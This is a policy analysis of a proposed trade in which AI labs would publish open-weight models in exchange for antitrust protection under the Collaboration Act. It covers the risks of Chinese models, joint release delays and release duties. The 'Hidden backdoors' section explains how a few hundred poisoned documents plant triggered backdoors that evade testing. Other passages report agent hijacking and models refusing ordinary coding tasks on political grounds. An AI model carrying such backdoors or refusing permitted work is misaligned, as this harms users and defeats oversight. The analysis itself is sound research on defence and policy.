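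Chinese chatbots' accuracy also varies by topic. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, asked five of them about ten false claims. They were most likely to repeat the claims about Taiwan's politics, in both English and Mandarin, and more likely to debunk a viral hoax about Americans panic-buying televisions. NewsGuard also put two of the ten claims to ten Western models, and almost all of them contradicted both, according to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low cost open source AI models*. Two claims are too few for a strong comparison, but the result agrees with CAISI's.

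Businesses may notice refusals more than slanted answers. Booz Allen asked AI models for code that Beijing would dislike, such as a whistleblower platform for Chinese dissidents, and posed as the FBI. MiniMax M2.5 refused 80% of such tasks, Qwen3-Coder 54%, Kimi K2.5 32% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 8%, compared with 2% for Claude. MiniMax's model also repeatedly refused to check the code of an American weapons system for security flaws. A refusal is at least visible, so the user can turn to another model.

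These habits are in the weights. CrowdStrike ran R1 without any outside filter, and the model still refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, sometimes after planning the whole program. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a pattern of internal activity in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that corresponds to alignment with the Chinese government. The researchers measured how strengthening and weakening this pattern affected answers about subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Tibet. Anyone with the weights can attempt the same adjustment, but customers of a closed service cannot.

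### Hidden backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when a model's input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase. Ordinary tests can easily miss it, because the model behaves normally the rest of the time.

The memo cites *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that about 250 tampered documents in the training text were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, even though the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Many researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

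In the main experiment, the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish. A backdoor that subtly sabotaged a power company's software would be much harder to plant, and today's leading models are far larger than the ones in the study.

More importantly, the study is about attacks by outsiders, who plant documents where a developer will collect them, for example on the public web. American labs train on the public web too. A Chinese lab that wanted a backdoor would not be limited to 250 documents, because it controls all of its model's training. The finding is therefore a reason to worry about every model and adds little to the case against Chinese models in particular.

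The Manhattan Institute memo notes that Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with state intelligence work, but it also concedes that there is no public evidence of a state-planted backdoor in a Chinese model. That is weak reassurance, since a tester who doesn't know the trigger would probably never see the behavior. Still, planting a backdoor would be risky for Beijing, because researchers all over the world would keep copies of the weights, and a single discovery could ruin the reputation of every Chinese lab.

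An attacker would also have to get the trigger to the model. That is difficult if the model runs on an isolated machine and easy if it reads incoming email. Gupta, Fuller and Speer argue that for critical systems such as water and electricity, "the burden of proof should not rest on the user". This is reasonable for a water utility, but no developer can currently prove that its model has no backdoor, so applying this rule strictly would exclude American models too.

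### What self-hosting and American weights would change

A company that worries about Chinese models can run the weights on its own servers, or it can switch to an American open-weight model. Self-hosting ends the most familiar danger, that a Chinese company will collect its data, but leaves the memo's four dangers in place:

| Danger | Chinese weights on the company's own servers | American weights on the same servers |
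|---|---|---|
| Developer collects the data | Gone | Gone |
| Developer alters or withdraws the model | Gone for the downloaded version | Gone for the downloaded version |
| Outsider hijacks an agent | Remains, but the company can limit what the agent may do | Remains, probably at a lower rate |
| Criminals misuse the model | Remains | Remains |
| Insecure code | Remains, but the company can test the code | Ordinary flaws remain; Chinese political triggers are unlikely |
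| Official narratives | Remain, but the company can try to retrain the model | Beijing's are unlikely; the developer may have its own slant |
| Hidden backdoor | Remains | Remains possible, with a different developer to trust |

CAISI and CrowdStrike tested downloaded weights rather than the developers' services, so the dangers they found remain when a company hosts a model itself. Self-hosting can even increase the danger if the developer's service has filters that the company does not replace. But a company that hosts a model also decides which files an agent can open and whether it can send email, and a hijacked agent can't leak a password if it can't send anything outside the company. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face argues that safety "increasingly depends on the whole system around a model" (quoted in Hall, 2026, *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*).

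Criminal misuse is the risk that American open-weight models would reduce least. Criminals could strip the safeguards from American models too. The Chinese weights already online will stay there, so criminals who prefer DeepSeek could keep using it even if hospitals switched to American models.

American open-weight models could help most with hijacking, where the company that chooses the model is also the potential victim. In 2025, replacing a DeepSeek model with gpt-oss would have been at least as safe and probably much safer. The advantage over GLM-5.2 is less certain. The American models in CAISI's 2026 security tests were closed ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Booz Allen's only American model was also closed. A lab taking part in the trade would publish an older or smaller model.

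Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) argues that all models, whatever their nationality, should have to pass the same tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that singling out Chinese models would be protectionism. This argument is persuasive for jailbreaks, hijacking and insecure code, since testers can measure all three and some Chinese models do well on them. It is less persuasive for backdoors. If tests cannot rule out sabotage, a buyer has to consider who built the model and who could put pressure on them, and an American utility has good reason to prefer a company subject to American courts.

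A buyer in India or Brazil may see this differently. Switching to American weights would replace a developer subject to Chinese law with one subject to American law. The buyer could not check the American lab's training data either, because the trade would require the lab to publish only the weights. The memo's goal is for American technology to be the foundation for the whole world, but the argument from trust is weaker abroad than in the United States.

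American buyers cannot be sure of avoiding these risks by choosing a model from an American company. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and it often showed the same biases more strongly. The American models released in 2026 that were built on Chinese ones may have inherited similar biases. If Congress wanted the trade to reduce these dangers, it would have to require labs to release models that are not built on Chinese ones.

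## The antitrust protection that the labs want

How much the labs want antitrust protection depends on what they would use it for. Competitors can probably warn each other about an attack legally already, so protection would mainly give them certainty. But they would probably break the law by agreeing to hold back a product, even for safety's sake.

### Why cooperating on security can be illegal

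Section 1 of the Sherman Act, read literally, would forbid almost any business contract, so the Supreme Court treats it as a ban on only unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts decide what is unreasonable in two ways, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets, rig bids or restrict output are illegal per se, or in themselves. Once a plaintiff proves such an agreement, the court does not ask whether it did any harm. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

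If two labs exchange technical warnings, they do not restrict anyone's output, so a court would very likely apply the rule of reason and might well find no harm. An agreement to postpone new models would restrict output, at least for a while. According to Holland & Knight, a court would view labs that invested together in safety research, with each setting its own timetable, much more favorably than labs that promised each other to slow down.

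Safety is a poor defense under either test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had barred its members from bidding against each other on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the rule of reason is about effects on competition and doesn't allow a defense that competition itself is dangerous. Labs that jointly delayed a model could face the same objection even if everyone agreed that the model was dangerous.

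The labs' lawyers also have to consider private plaintiffs, who can collect three times their losses if they win. If a joint delay cost 10 million subscribers $5 each, the loss would be $50 million, and the labs would owe $150 million plus the plaintiffs' legal fees. Many people could sue, and the September suit against four AI companies shows that the threat is real.

In 2000, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share the enforcement of federal antitrust law, published guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024 without a replacement. The guidelines did not specifically address AI, but Schnabel and Crane argue in Just Security that they gave companies some reassurance about how the agencies viewed such projects, and that withdrawing them added to the uncertainty. Schnabel and Crane's organization, the Law Reform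 Institute, drafted a legislative proposal on the subject in 2025, advised the sponsors of the Collaboration Act and supports the bill.

A company can still ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a planned project, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Either can take months, but a lab that discovers an attack wants to warn its competitors within a day. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection to research ventures that notify the government, but it suits formal contracts better than quick calls between security researchers.

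### The cybersecurity precedent

Companies had already raised the same worry about sharing information on cyberattacks. In 2014 the two agencies found that some firms would not share it with competitors because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. That April the agencies issued a joint statement saying they did not believe antitrust was, or should be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The statement dealt with technical material, such as the signatures companies use to recognize an attack. Mondaq, a site that publishes legal briefings, contrasts this with information about prices, output, customers and costs, which competitors could use to collude.

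The statement could not bind private plaintiffs or state governments, and some uncertainty remained. Twenty months later, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets private companies share certain information, or help each other, for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law. Schnabel and Crane concede that the law may have changed little about what was legal, and they see clarity as its main benefit.

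The 2015 Act is a good precedent for exchanging warnings about distillation but a weak one for a joint delay, because companies can share a virus's signature without having to stop selling a product.

The 2015 Act may also lapse. Congress originally enacted it for ten years and has since extended it only to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). A lapse would complicate the Collaboration Act, which takes its definition of "antitrust laws" from the 2015 Act.

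### What the Collaboration Act covers

The bill text published by the U.S. Senate sponsors protects cooperation only if it concerns a "covered artificial intelligence security risk". There are six, each defined as the potential for AI to do one of the following:

1. Be stolen, distilled, weaponized or otherwise exploited by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by an entity one of them controls, in a way that poses a significant threat to national security.
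2. Substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. Disrupt critical infrastructure, or cause a loss of control over it, with a significant impact on security or on public health or safety.
4. Substantially reduce people's ability to oversee, restrict or shut down the AI, for instance because it deceives them.
5. Improve itself or other AI without human direction, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
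6. Be vulnerable to unauthorized access that creates a substantial risk of any of the above, or that benefits one of the four countries.

The definition of unauthorized access includes copying a model's weights and systematically querying the model to distill it. But the bill does not cover every case of distillation. If a startup in Paris or Texas copied an American model to save money, the developer could not rely on the first risk. The developer could rely on the sixth only if the copying created one of the other dangers or benefited one of the four countries.

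The bill then protects two kinds of conduct on different terms:

| | Exchanging information or assistance | Agreeing to delay or limit AI |
|---|---|---|
| What companies may do | Share data, software, hardware, staff and other help | Jointly hold back the release, use, development, training or testing of AI |
| Notice to the Justice Department | None | In writing, before the delay or limit begins |
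| Government approval | Not necessary | Not necessary |
| Express bar on price-fixing, market allocation, monopolizing and boycotts | Yes | No |
| Who must prove good faith and purpose | The companies | The companies |

Both kinds of cooperation must have the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, though the bill defines that phrase to allow an "insubstantial part" of the action to serve other ends. The allowance matters because the labs' motives will usually be mixed. A lab that stops a Chinese company from distilling its model protects both national security and its own revenue, and a plaintiff would surely point to the revenue.

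The protection is an affirmative defense, so it would not prevent a lawsuit. A company that was sued would have to prove that it had, more likely than not, acted in good faith and solely for the permitted purpose. This is much weaker protection than immunity, since the company might spend years in court before winning. A cautious lawyer would still want to review each exchange and keep records of its purpose, though a list of covered risks should make the review quicker.

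### An example of sharing information

Suppose Lab A notices 600 accounts sending its model similar programming questions, day and night, through a handful of network addresses, and suspects a Chinese competitor. Its security team sends Lab B the account details, the addresses and a set of hashed prompts. Hashing turns a text into a short code, and identical texts produce the same code, so Lab B can check whether it has received the same prompts without Lab A disclosing them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has recommended sharing all three kinds of data, according to Just Security.

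Lab B finds 400 matching accounts and closes them. One belonged to a legitimate software company, which sues both labs for conspiring to shut it out.

Under current law, the labs would argue that they had only exchanged technical information and that Lab B had made its own decision. They would probably win, but at considerable expense. Under the Collaboration Act, they could also show that the exchange concerned possible distillation by a Chinese company. They might not need to prove who was behind the accounts, because the bill defines a covered risk as a potential for harm. They would have to show good faith, and Lab B would also have to show that it had used the data only for security and had reasonable internal controls on it, such as keeping the list away from its sales staff.

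The labs could easily lose the protection by going further. If Lab A mentioned what the 600 accounts had been paying, it would be sharing price information, which the bill excludes. If the labs agreed to close every account on a common list, the software company could call that a boycott, which the bill also excludes from this kind of protection. The labs might then have to treat the list as an agreement to limit the use of AI, and notify the Justice Department first. The provision clearly lets labs work together to identify distillers, but it is less clear whether they can also act together against them.

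### An example of delaying a release

Now suppose that three labs are about to release models that are equally good at breaking into computer systems. Each would prefer to let only trusted partners use its model for the first 60 days, so that they can repair their systems before criminals and Chinese labs get access. If lab $i$ opens its model to the public on day $t_i$, a Chinese lab can begin distilling these abilities on day

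$$T = \min(t_1, t_2, t_3).$$

If Lab A waits until day 60 while the other two release on day 0, $T$ is still 0, and Lab A loses two months of sales without delaying anyone. If all three wait, $T$ is 60. Each lab therefore has a reason to hold back only if the others do, which is the best argument for protecting joint delays. Schnabel and Crane make this argument without the notation. It assumes that the models are close substitutes and that no Chinese lab gains access through one of the trusted partners.

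An agreement to wait 60 days might be illegal per se today. Under the Act, the labs would first have to send written notice to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They could then begin the delay immediately, because the bill has no waiting period. The bill also sets no maximum length for a delay.

The Attorney General could ask a court to stop the labs from delaying the new models. The exemption would not prevent this if the labs failed to prove their good faith and exclusive purpose, or if the government showed that the delay was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. The government could argue, for example, that hospitals and power companies needed the models to find flaws in their own software, and that a Chinese model with similar capabilities would arrive within weeks anyway.

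The public would probably not learn of the notice from the government, because the bill exempts it from freedom-of-information requests and lets the department use it only in deciding whether to seek an injunction. Secrecy is sensible when a notice describes an unrepaired weakness, but it also means that customers might not know the labs had agreed on a delay that would hurt them.

Schnabel and Crane say labs could also usefully coordinate on the access they give the government before release. The White House asks labs to voluntarily let the government examine new frontier models for 30 days before releasing them. Several labs might prefer to give the government more time, or access earlier in development, but fear falling behind if they do so alone.

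### The missing bar on price-fixing

The bill summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office lists price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolization under "What Stays Illegal", without distinguishing between the two kinds of cooperation. The clause in the bill that rules them out applies only to exchanges of information and assistance. According to the summary, companies must also give notice before "any coordinated action", but the bill requires notice only for delays and limits.

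There is a good reason not to bar boycotts when protecting joint delays. If three labs refuse to sell a model to the general public for 60 days, their customers could reasonably call it a boycott, and a bar on boycotts might cancel the protection. The same reasoning doesn't apply to prices, because labs can postpone a release without discussing what they will charge afterward.

Ordinary price-fixing would remain illegal, since no lab could show that it had raised its subscription fees exclusively to reduce a security risk. It is less clear whether labs could use price to restrict access. For example, three labs might agree to charge at least $1,000 a month for a model with hacking skills, arguing that a high price keeps out casual criminals. They could describe this as "otherwise limiting" the model's use, a phrase from the bill. A court might well reject the argument, but Congress could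 settle the matter by extending the bar on price-fixing and price exchanges to joint delays.

### The defense bill and the Act's progress

The Act's sponsors have tried to pass its main ideas as part of the annual defense policy bill, which Congress almost always enacts. On June 18, 2026, Representative Bob Latta, a Republican from Ohio, offered an earlier version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Latta's amendment was harder on the labs. They would have had to notify the FTC as well as the Justice Department before a joint delay, and either agency could have sought an injunction. The labs would also have lost the exemption if either agency determined that they were acting in bad faith or restraining competition unreasonably.

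The bill of July 23 is considerably more generous to the labs than the June amendment was five weeks earlier. It drops the FTC from these provisions and has a court decide whether the labs have met their burden. It also protects agreements to delay AI, while the June amendment protected the exchange of information to coordinate a delay.

Accounts differ on the exemption's status in the defense bill. In mid-September, NDTV Profit carried a report, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the legislation "has been folded into" the bill. Two days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year, before negotiations. The word "sought" in the headline suggests that the exemption was no longer certain to stay in the bill.

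The defense bill has itself moved slowly. The House passed its version, which would renew the 2015 cybersecurity law through 2035. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate failed 50–46 on July 14, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, and the chamber had still not taken up the bill by early November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that members of Congress were still trying to add provisions on chip exports to the bill that month. It therefore remains a possible route for an AI exemption too.

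The Collaboration Act has not become law as a separate bill either. The House version, H.R. 9914, has nine sponsors from both parties. It went to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy showed no further action by late August. If the Act doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. Schiff is a Democrat, which may help, but the incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, and a bill that helps those companies could be hard to pass.

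### The wider waiver for slowing AI down

On September 12, 2026, seven weeks after the sponsors introduced the Act, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". It urged AI companies to slow the development of their most capable systems until safety research could catch up. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk endorsed the call the same day.

Holland & Knight describes a three-step plan. First, each company would give outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, which it can do without consulting a competitor. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits. They might pause work on any model that could break into computers on its own until it passed certain tests, or cap the computing power used for training. Third, governments would extend the limits to the rest of the world. Amodei acknowledged that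 some of this coordination was legally difficult and wrote in a footnote that it might need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions".

This waiver differs from the Collaboration Act. A lab that wanted only to report fraudulent accounts to its competitors would have no use for it. By early October, according to Koenig, AI companies were seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, whereas the Act requires a specific risk and a defined restriction each time.

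But the Act would allow a good part of what Amodei proposed, with some conditions. NDTV Profit gave the usual description of it, a narrow carveout for sharing information, but it also protects agreements to limit the "development" and "training" of AI. Its list of risks includes AI that improves itself, so three labs that feared this could notify the Justice Department and jointly cap the computing power they used to train such systems. If someone sued, the labs would have to prove their purpose in court, and a vague wish to give safety researchers more time would probably not be specific enough.

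Without a new law, a joint slowdown is legally risky. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause, even if each participant could verify that the others were complying.

### Do the labs need an exemption?

The most direct evidence that antitrust law discourages cooperation comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified before a House cybersecurity subcommittee on June 4, 2026 (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Just Security quotes Meserole as saying that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had "not had a conversation about how to counter it, given existing antitrust concerns". Meserole added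 that the information that would expose a distillation campaign is spread across many companies.

Schnabel and Crane report that employees of leading labs often say the same in off-the-record meetings. By their account, the law is too unclear for a lab's lawyers to let researchers simply call their counterparts at other labs. Small companies have fewer lawyers to ask, and most don't belong to the forum. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, doesn't belong to it either.

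This is good evidence that the labs' lawyers are cautious, but weaker evidence that the law gives them reason to be. Schnabel and Crane cite no case in which anyone sued competitors for sharing information about a security threat. They also admit that competition and personal rivalries keep the labs from working together, and a company that would rather not tell its competitors about its weaknesses can conveniently cite antitrust law as the reason.

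OpenAI's Chris Lehane, by contrast, saw no need for a waiver. He said in mid-September that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, and compared this to airlines' cooperation on safety. So three of the forum's largest members were cooperating on something three months after Meserole's testimony, under the same law. But Lehane had an obvious reason to call the work legal, since OpenAI was already doing it. It is also unclear from his remark whether the three had discussed blocking distillers or delaying models, which are the harder cases.

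Current and former antitrust officials mostly doubt that the labs need special treatment, though for different reasons. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson suspects the labs' motives. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said on September 15, as quoted by Mondaq. The worry is that safety rules would be expensive for startups to follow, while an exemption would let the established labs compete less with each other. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies share this worry, PYMNTS reported. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the request for an exemption "a ruse".

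Ferguson's objection is strong against joint limits on development. If the leading labs agreed to train no model above a certain size, none would have to fear another pulling ahead, and each could save billions of dollars on computing. The objection is much weaker against sharing the details of fraudulent accounts, which doesn't raise anyone's costs. But a group of large labs could still gain an advantage by keeping useful warnings from smaller competitors. The Collaboration Act would protect startups that take part, but it wouldn't require the large labs to include them.

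Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws can deal with dangerous products and that AI has no exemption from them. Her argument supports regulating each lab but doesn't address what the labs may tell one another. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Antitrust Division, said that legitimate cooperation on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, took a similar view and offered a meeting to any frontier lab with a specific concern.

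If Kanter is right about sharing warnings, an exemption for it would be harmless but not very valuable. Schnabel and Crane could reply that the 2015 law was useful because it reassured companies about conduct that was already mostly legal. Kanter's argument doesn't cover joint delays, though. A court might well find an agreement to hold back a model illegal whatever its purpose, and the labs cannot remove that risk by asking for a meeting.

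For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business association, asked a group of antitrust specialists how the law should treat competing firms that agree to slow or coordinate the rollout of new abilities for safety's sake. Most opposed a formal exemption even for these agreements, but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries adopting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. The Chamber published selected comments without names or a count, so they are better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each view was. It also didn't ask about exchanging warnings, which would probably have drawn milder objections.

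Guidance could come fairly soon. The administration promised in April 2026 to help companies coordinate against distillation, and Woodward's department is considering an updated statement on AI safety. The two agencies have also asked for comments on replacing the guidelines they withdrew. The research organization RAND and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, were among those who urged the agencies to cover AI security. Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that policymakers already have the tools to ease the labs' fears.

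FTC chairman Ferguson will have some influence over what happens next. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump's new AI task force named him one of its vice chairs in October. The same month, the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent security incidents in a consumer protection investigation. Lawyers responding to those subpoenas may not find a friendly statement from the agency very reassuring.

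A statement like the 2014 one would probably be enough to get the labs to share most warnings, even though it would not bind private plaintiffs. It would do little for joint delays, because an agency can promise not to sue, but only Congress can make an illegal agreement legal. If the Justice Department tells the labs that they may freely share warnings about distillation, the most valuable thing Congress could still offer them in the Manhattan Institute's trade is permission to slow down together, which is the protection that antitrust officials trust least.

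## What the labs would owe, and whether they would accept

The labs would have to publish models in exchange for antitrust protection. Whether they accept depends on which models, how soon, and how much protection they would get.

### The release duty

Under the Manhattan Institute's proposal, only labs that claim the safe harbor would owe anything. They would have to publish "capable open-weight versions" of their models on a schedule developers could predict, after independent evaluators approved each version.

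The requirement that the models be "capable" is demanding. Gupta, Fuller and Speer want releases strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, while the standard in the institute's newsletter is only that the models compete with them. Under either standard, a model that qualified in January might not qualify in July, because the Chinese labs would have released new models by then.

The duty also depends on what "versions" means. OpenAI built gpt-oss as a separate model instead of publishing the weights of one it was already selling. If a model like that counts, a lab could meet the duty without exposing any of its commercial models. The duty would be more burdensome if the weights had to come from a model the lab has sold.

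A statute would need more precise terms. The right-hand column below illustrates one possible set, which uses invented thresholds and is not the authors' own design.

| Term | The memo's summary | One way to write it into law |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes releases | Labs that claim the safe harbor | Companies that claim it and have trained a model with more than a set amount of computing |
| Capable | Strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives | Scores at least as high as the best Chinese open-weight model of six months earlier, on tests that a federal agency picks |
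| Schedule | Predictable | One release a year, on a date the lab announces 12 months ahead |
| Evaluation | Independent, and before release | An evaluator the agency appoints has 60 days to decide |

The law would also have to deal with failed evaluations. If failing excused a lab from publishing, the lab could submit its most dangerous model every year, fail, and keep its protection. So a lab whose model failed should have to offer a safer one soon afterward, perhaps within 90 days.

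Congress would have to name the evaluator. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the White House already has a review framework for new models, but that it is voluntary and apparently excludes open-weight ones, and that the administration doesn't plan to publish it. The labs' own evaluations are no substitute. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than models already available, but it did so under its own rules and without outside oversight, as Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out.

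The license also matters, because a lab could publish a model's weights and forbid most businesses from using them. According to the memo, 81% of Chinese releases above 20 billion parameters carry the Apache 2.0 or MIT license, compared with 29% of American ones. Both licenses allow almost any use, including commercial use. A release under stricter terms would do little to win over developers who now use Qwen.

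Others have proposed harsher and milder duties. In *An open letter to Dario*, Jake Gold (2026), who builds AI infrastructure, asked Anthropic's chief executive to support a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. Anthropic would have had to publish the weights of its flagship, Fable, on the day it went on sale. Gold wants the law because it would slow frontier AI development, and he admits that it would require real sacrifice from Anthropic. The law would exempt models that a company used only internally, so it would also give labs a reason to keep their best models to themselves.

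At the other extreme, *Position* (2025), a paper on "analog" models, proposes requiring frontier labs to release only small stand-ins for their large models. Outside researchers could use these to study how the large models work, and the labs would give up very little. But few companies would replace Qwen with a model made for research. The trade would require something in between, a model good enough to build a business on but released late enough that the lab can bear the loss.

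### Adding the duty to the Collaboration Act

The Collaboration Act does not require labs to release anything, but Congress could add that requirement to Section 3, which creates the exemption. The simplest way would be to make the required releases part of the defense, so that a lab facing a lawsuit would have to prove both that it had cooperated in good faith and that it had published what it owed.

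That would work badly. Suppose two labs wrongly identified a software company as a distiller and closed its account, and the company sued. It could defeat their defense by showing that one lab's most recent open-weight model, which had nothing to do with the case, was released a month late or scored slightly too low on a coding test. A judge would have to decide whether the model was "capable", and no lab could be sure it was protected when it warned a competitor.

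It would be better to have an agency settle the question in advance. A new subsection might read:

> (f) RELEASE CONDITION. Subsection (a) shall apply to a covered developer only if a release certificate was in effect for that developer at the time of the conduct. The Secretary of Commerce shall issue a certificate, valid for 12 months, to each covered developer that has published every model due under its release schedule.

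This wording is invented, but it shows the choices Congress would have to make. The bill needs the term "covered developer" because the U.S. Senate text protects cooperation between any two "non-Federal entities", which include ordinary companies and state and local governments. Without a narrower term, a hospital that accepted a warning from Anthropic about a stolen model would have to release an open-weight model of its own.

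Under the clause, a lab that misses a release would lose protection for whatever it did after its certificate ran out, but its earlier cooperation would stay protected. Congress could cancel the earlier protection too. That would deter labs from breaking their promises, but it would make the safe harbor much less valuable to them, since a warning shared in March could become illegal because of a release missed in November. Either way, only the lab in default should lose its defense, because its partners can't control when it publishes.

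Losing the certificate might not be enough of a penalty. A lab that no longer wanted to cooperate could stop publishing without losing anything it valued, and developers who had built on its models could no longer count on new ones. If Congress wanted a release schedule that businesses could rely on, it would have to bind labs for several years and fine those that left early.

The labs, too, would worry about a long commitment, because Congress could repeal the exemption or let it expire, as may soon happen to the cybersecurity law of 2015, after they had published weights they can't recall. A cautious lab would want protection guaranteed for at least as long as it had to keep releasing weights.

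### When an agreement to delay meets a release date

The Act would protect agreements to delay or limit the "release" of AI, and it doesn't distinguish between offering a model as a service and publishing its weights. If Congress added a duty to release open-weight models and changed nothing else, three labs could notify the Justice Department and jointly postpone releasing the models they owed.

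The labs would need a security reason, but one would always be available. Publishing weights makes a model easier to distill, and distillation by a Chinese company is a risk the Act covers when it poses a significant threat to national security. The labs would still have to prove that security was their exclusive purpose, and a court might be suspicious of companies that had agreed to keep their products scarce. But the case could take years, and the releases would be delayed in the meantime.

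Congress can't fix this just by giving the duty to release priority. A lab might discover a week before its release date that the model gives useful help with a biological weapon, and the law shouldn't force the lab to publish it. The sensible solution is to let the independent evaluator decide. Congress could specify in Section 3(d)'s rule of construction that the exemption doesn't cover an agreement to withhold a release due under subsection (f), except for a short emergency hold, perhaps 30 days, while the evaluator reviews the new evidence. Labs could still agree to delay their closed models.

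But those delays could indirectly postpone the open releases. Suppose the law required each lab to publish a model's weights 12 months after first selling access to it. A model that went on sale in January 2027 would be open in January 2028. If the labs jointly delayed the sale by six months, the weights would not come out until July 2028, without any lab breaking a rule. Fixed calendar dates would avoid this, because on each date the lab would have to publish its best model that had passed, even if its newest one was still on hold.

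Section 3(e) keeps notices of joint delays inside the Justice Department, so the Commerce Department could issue certificates without knowing that the labs had agreed to a delay. To fix this, Congress would have to let the Commerce Department read the notices.

The labs' influence over safety standards could also weaken the duty. In *The “Safety” Cartel*, aicentral argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold has some say over when a competitor's model clears it. Under the trade, the same labs might want their own models to fail, or at least to pass late. That is a good reason to keep them from choosing the evaluator or paying it directly.

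### What a lab would gain and lose

Leaving aside principle and politics, a lab would join if

$$V > R + K$$

where $V$ is the value of the cooperation that the exemption adds, $R$ is the profit the lab loses because customers can use the open weights, and $K$ is the value of the secrets that the weights expose. Cooperation that the lab would undertake anyway doesn't count toward $V$. By the same logic, the costs include only releases that it would not have made otherwise.

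Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab sells $10 billion of access to its models each year and keeps half as profit. Distillation costs it $400 million a year. If labs shared warnings freely, they could prevent a tenth of that loss, or $40 million, but half of the sharing would happen without any new law. The exemption would therefore save the lab $20 million, plus $5 million in legal costs. Publishing last year's model would move 2% of the lab's sales to other hosts, losing it $200 million in sales and $100 million in profit. The lab values the secrets it would expose at $20 million.

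| Invented figures, in millions of dollars a year | Narrow exemption (warnings only) | Broad exemption (warnings and joint delays) |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation losses prevented | 20 | 20 |
| Legal costs avoided | 5 | 5 |
| Value of joint delays to the lab | 0 | 150 |
| Total gain, $V$ | 25 | 175 |
| Lost profit, $R$ | 100 | 100 |
| Exposed secrets, $K$ | 20 | 20 |
| Does the lab join? | No | Yes |

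Under the narrow exemption, this lab would join only if the release cost it less than $5 million in profit, which is what it earns on 0.1 percent of its sales. The exact threshold isn't meaningful, but the reason it is so low probably applies to real labs. They would be giving away a product in return for an exemption that improves their ability to share warnings, which they can already do in part.

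$R$ could be much smaller than 2% of sales. Some customers who would take the open weights would otherwise have left for Qwen or DeepSeek, so the lab loses nothing when they choose its free model instead. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, told Tom's Hardware in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that OpenAI and Anthropic "don't have huge moats". A lab with a weaker hold on its customers gives up less by publishing an old model. The lab could also gain from a release if developers who started with its free model later paid for its best one.

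$V$ depends on which other labs join, because no lab can cooperate alone. If one lab joined and its competitors refused, it would have a defense but its partners would not, and their lawyers would be as cautious as before. Joint delays are even more fragile, because one lab outside the agreement can release its model and take the customers. Permission to delay is therefore worth close to nothing unless every leading lab joins, so the value of the trade to the other labs depends largely on whether the least willing one accepts.

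### OpenAI and Anthropic

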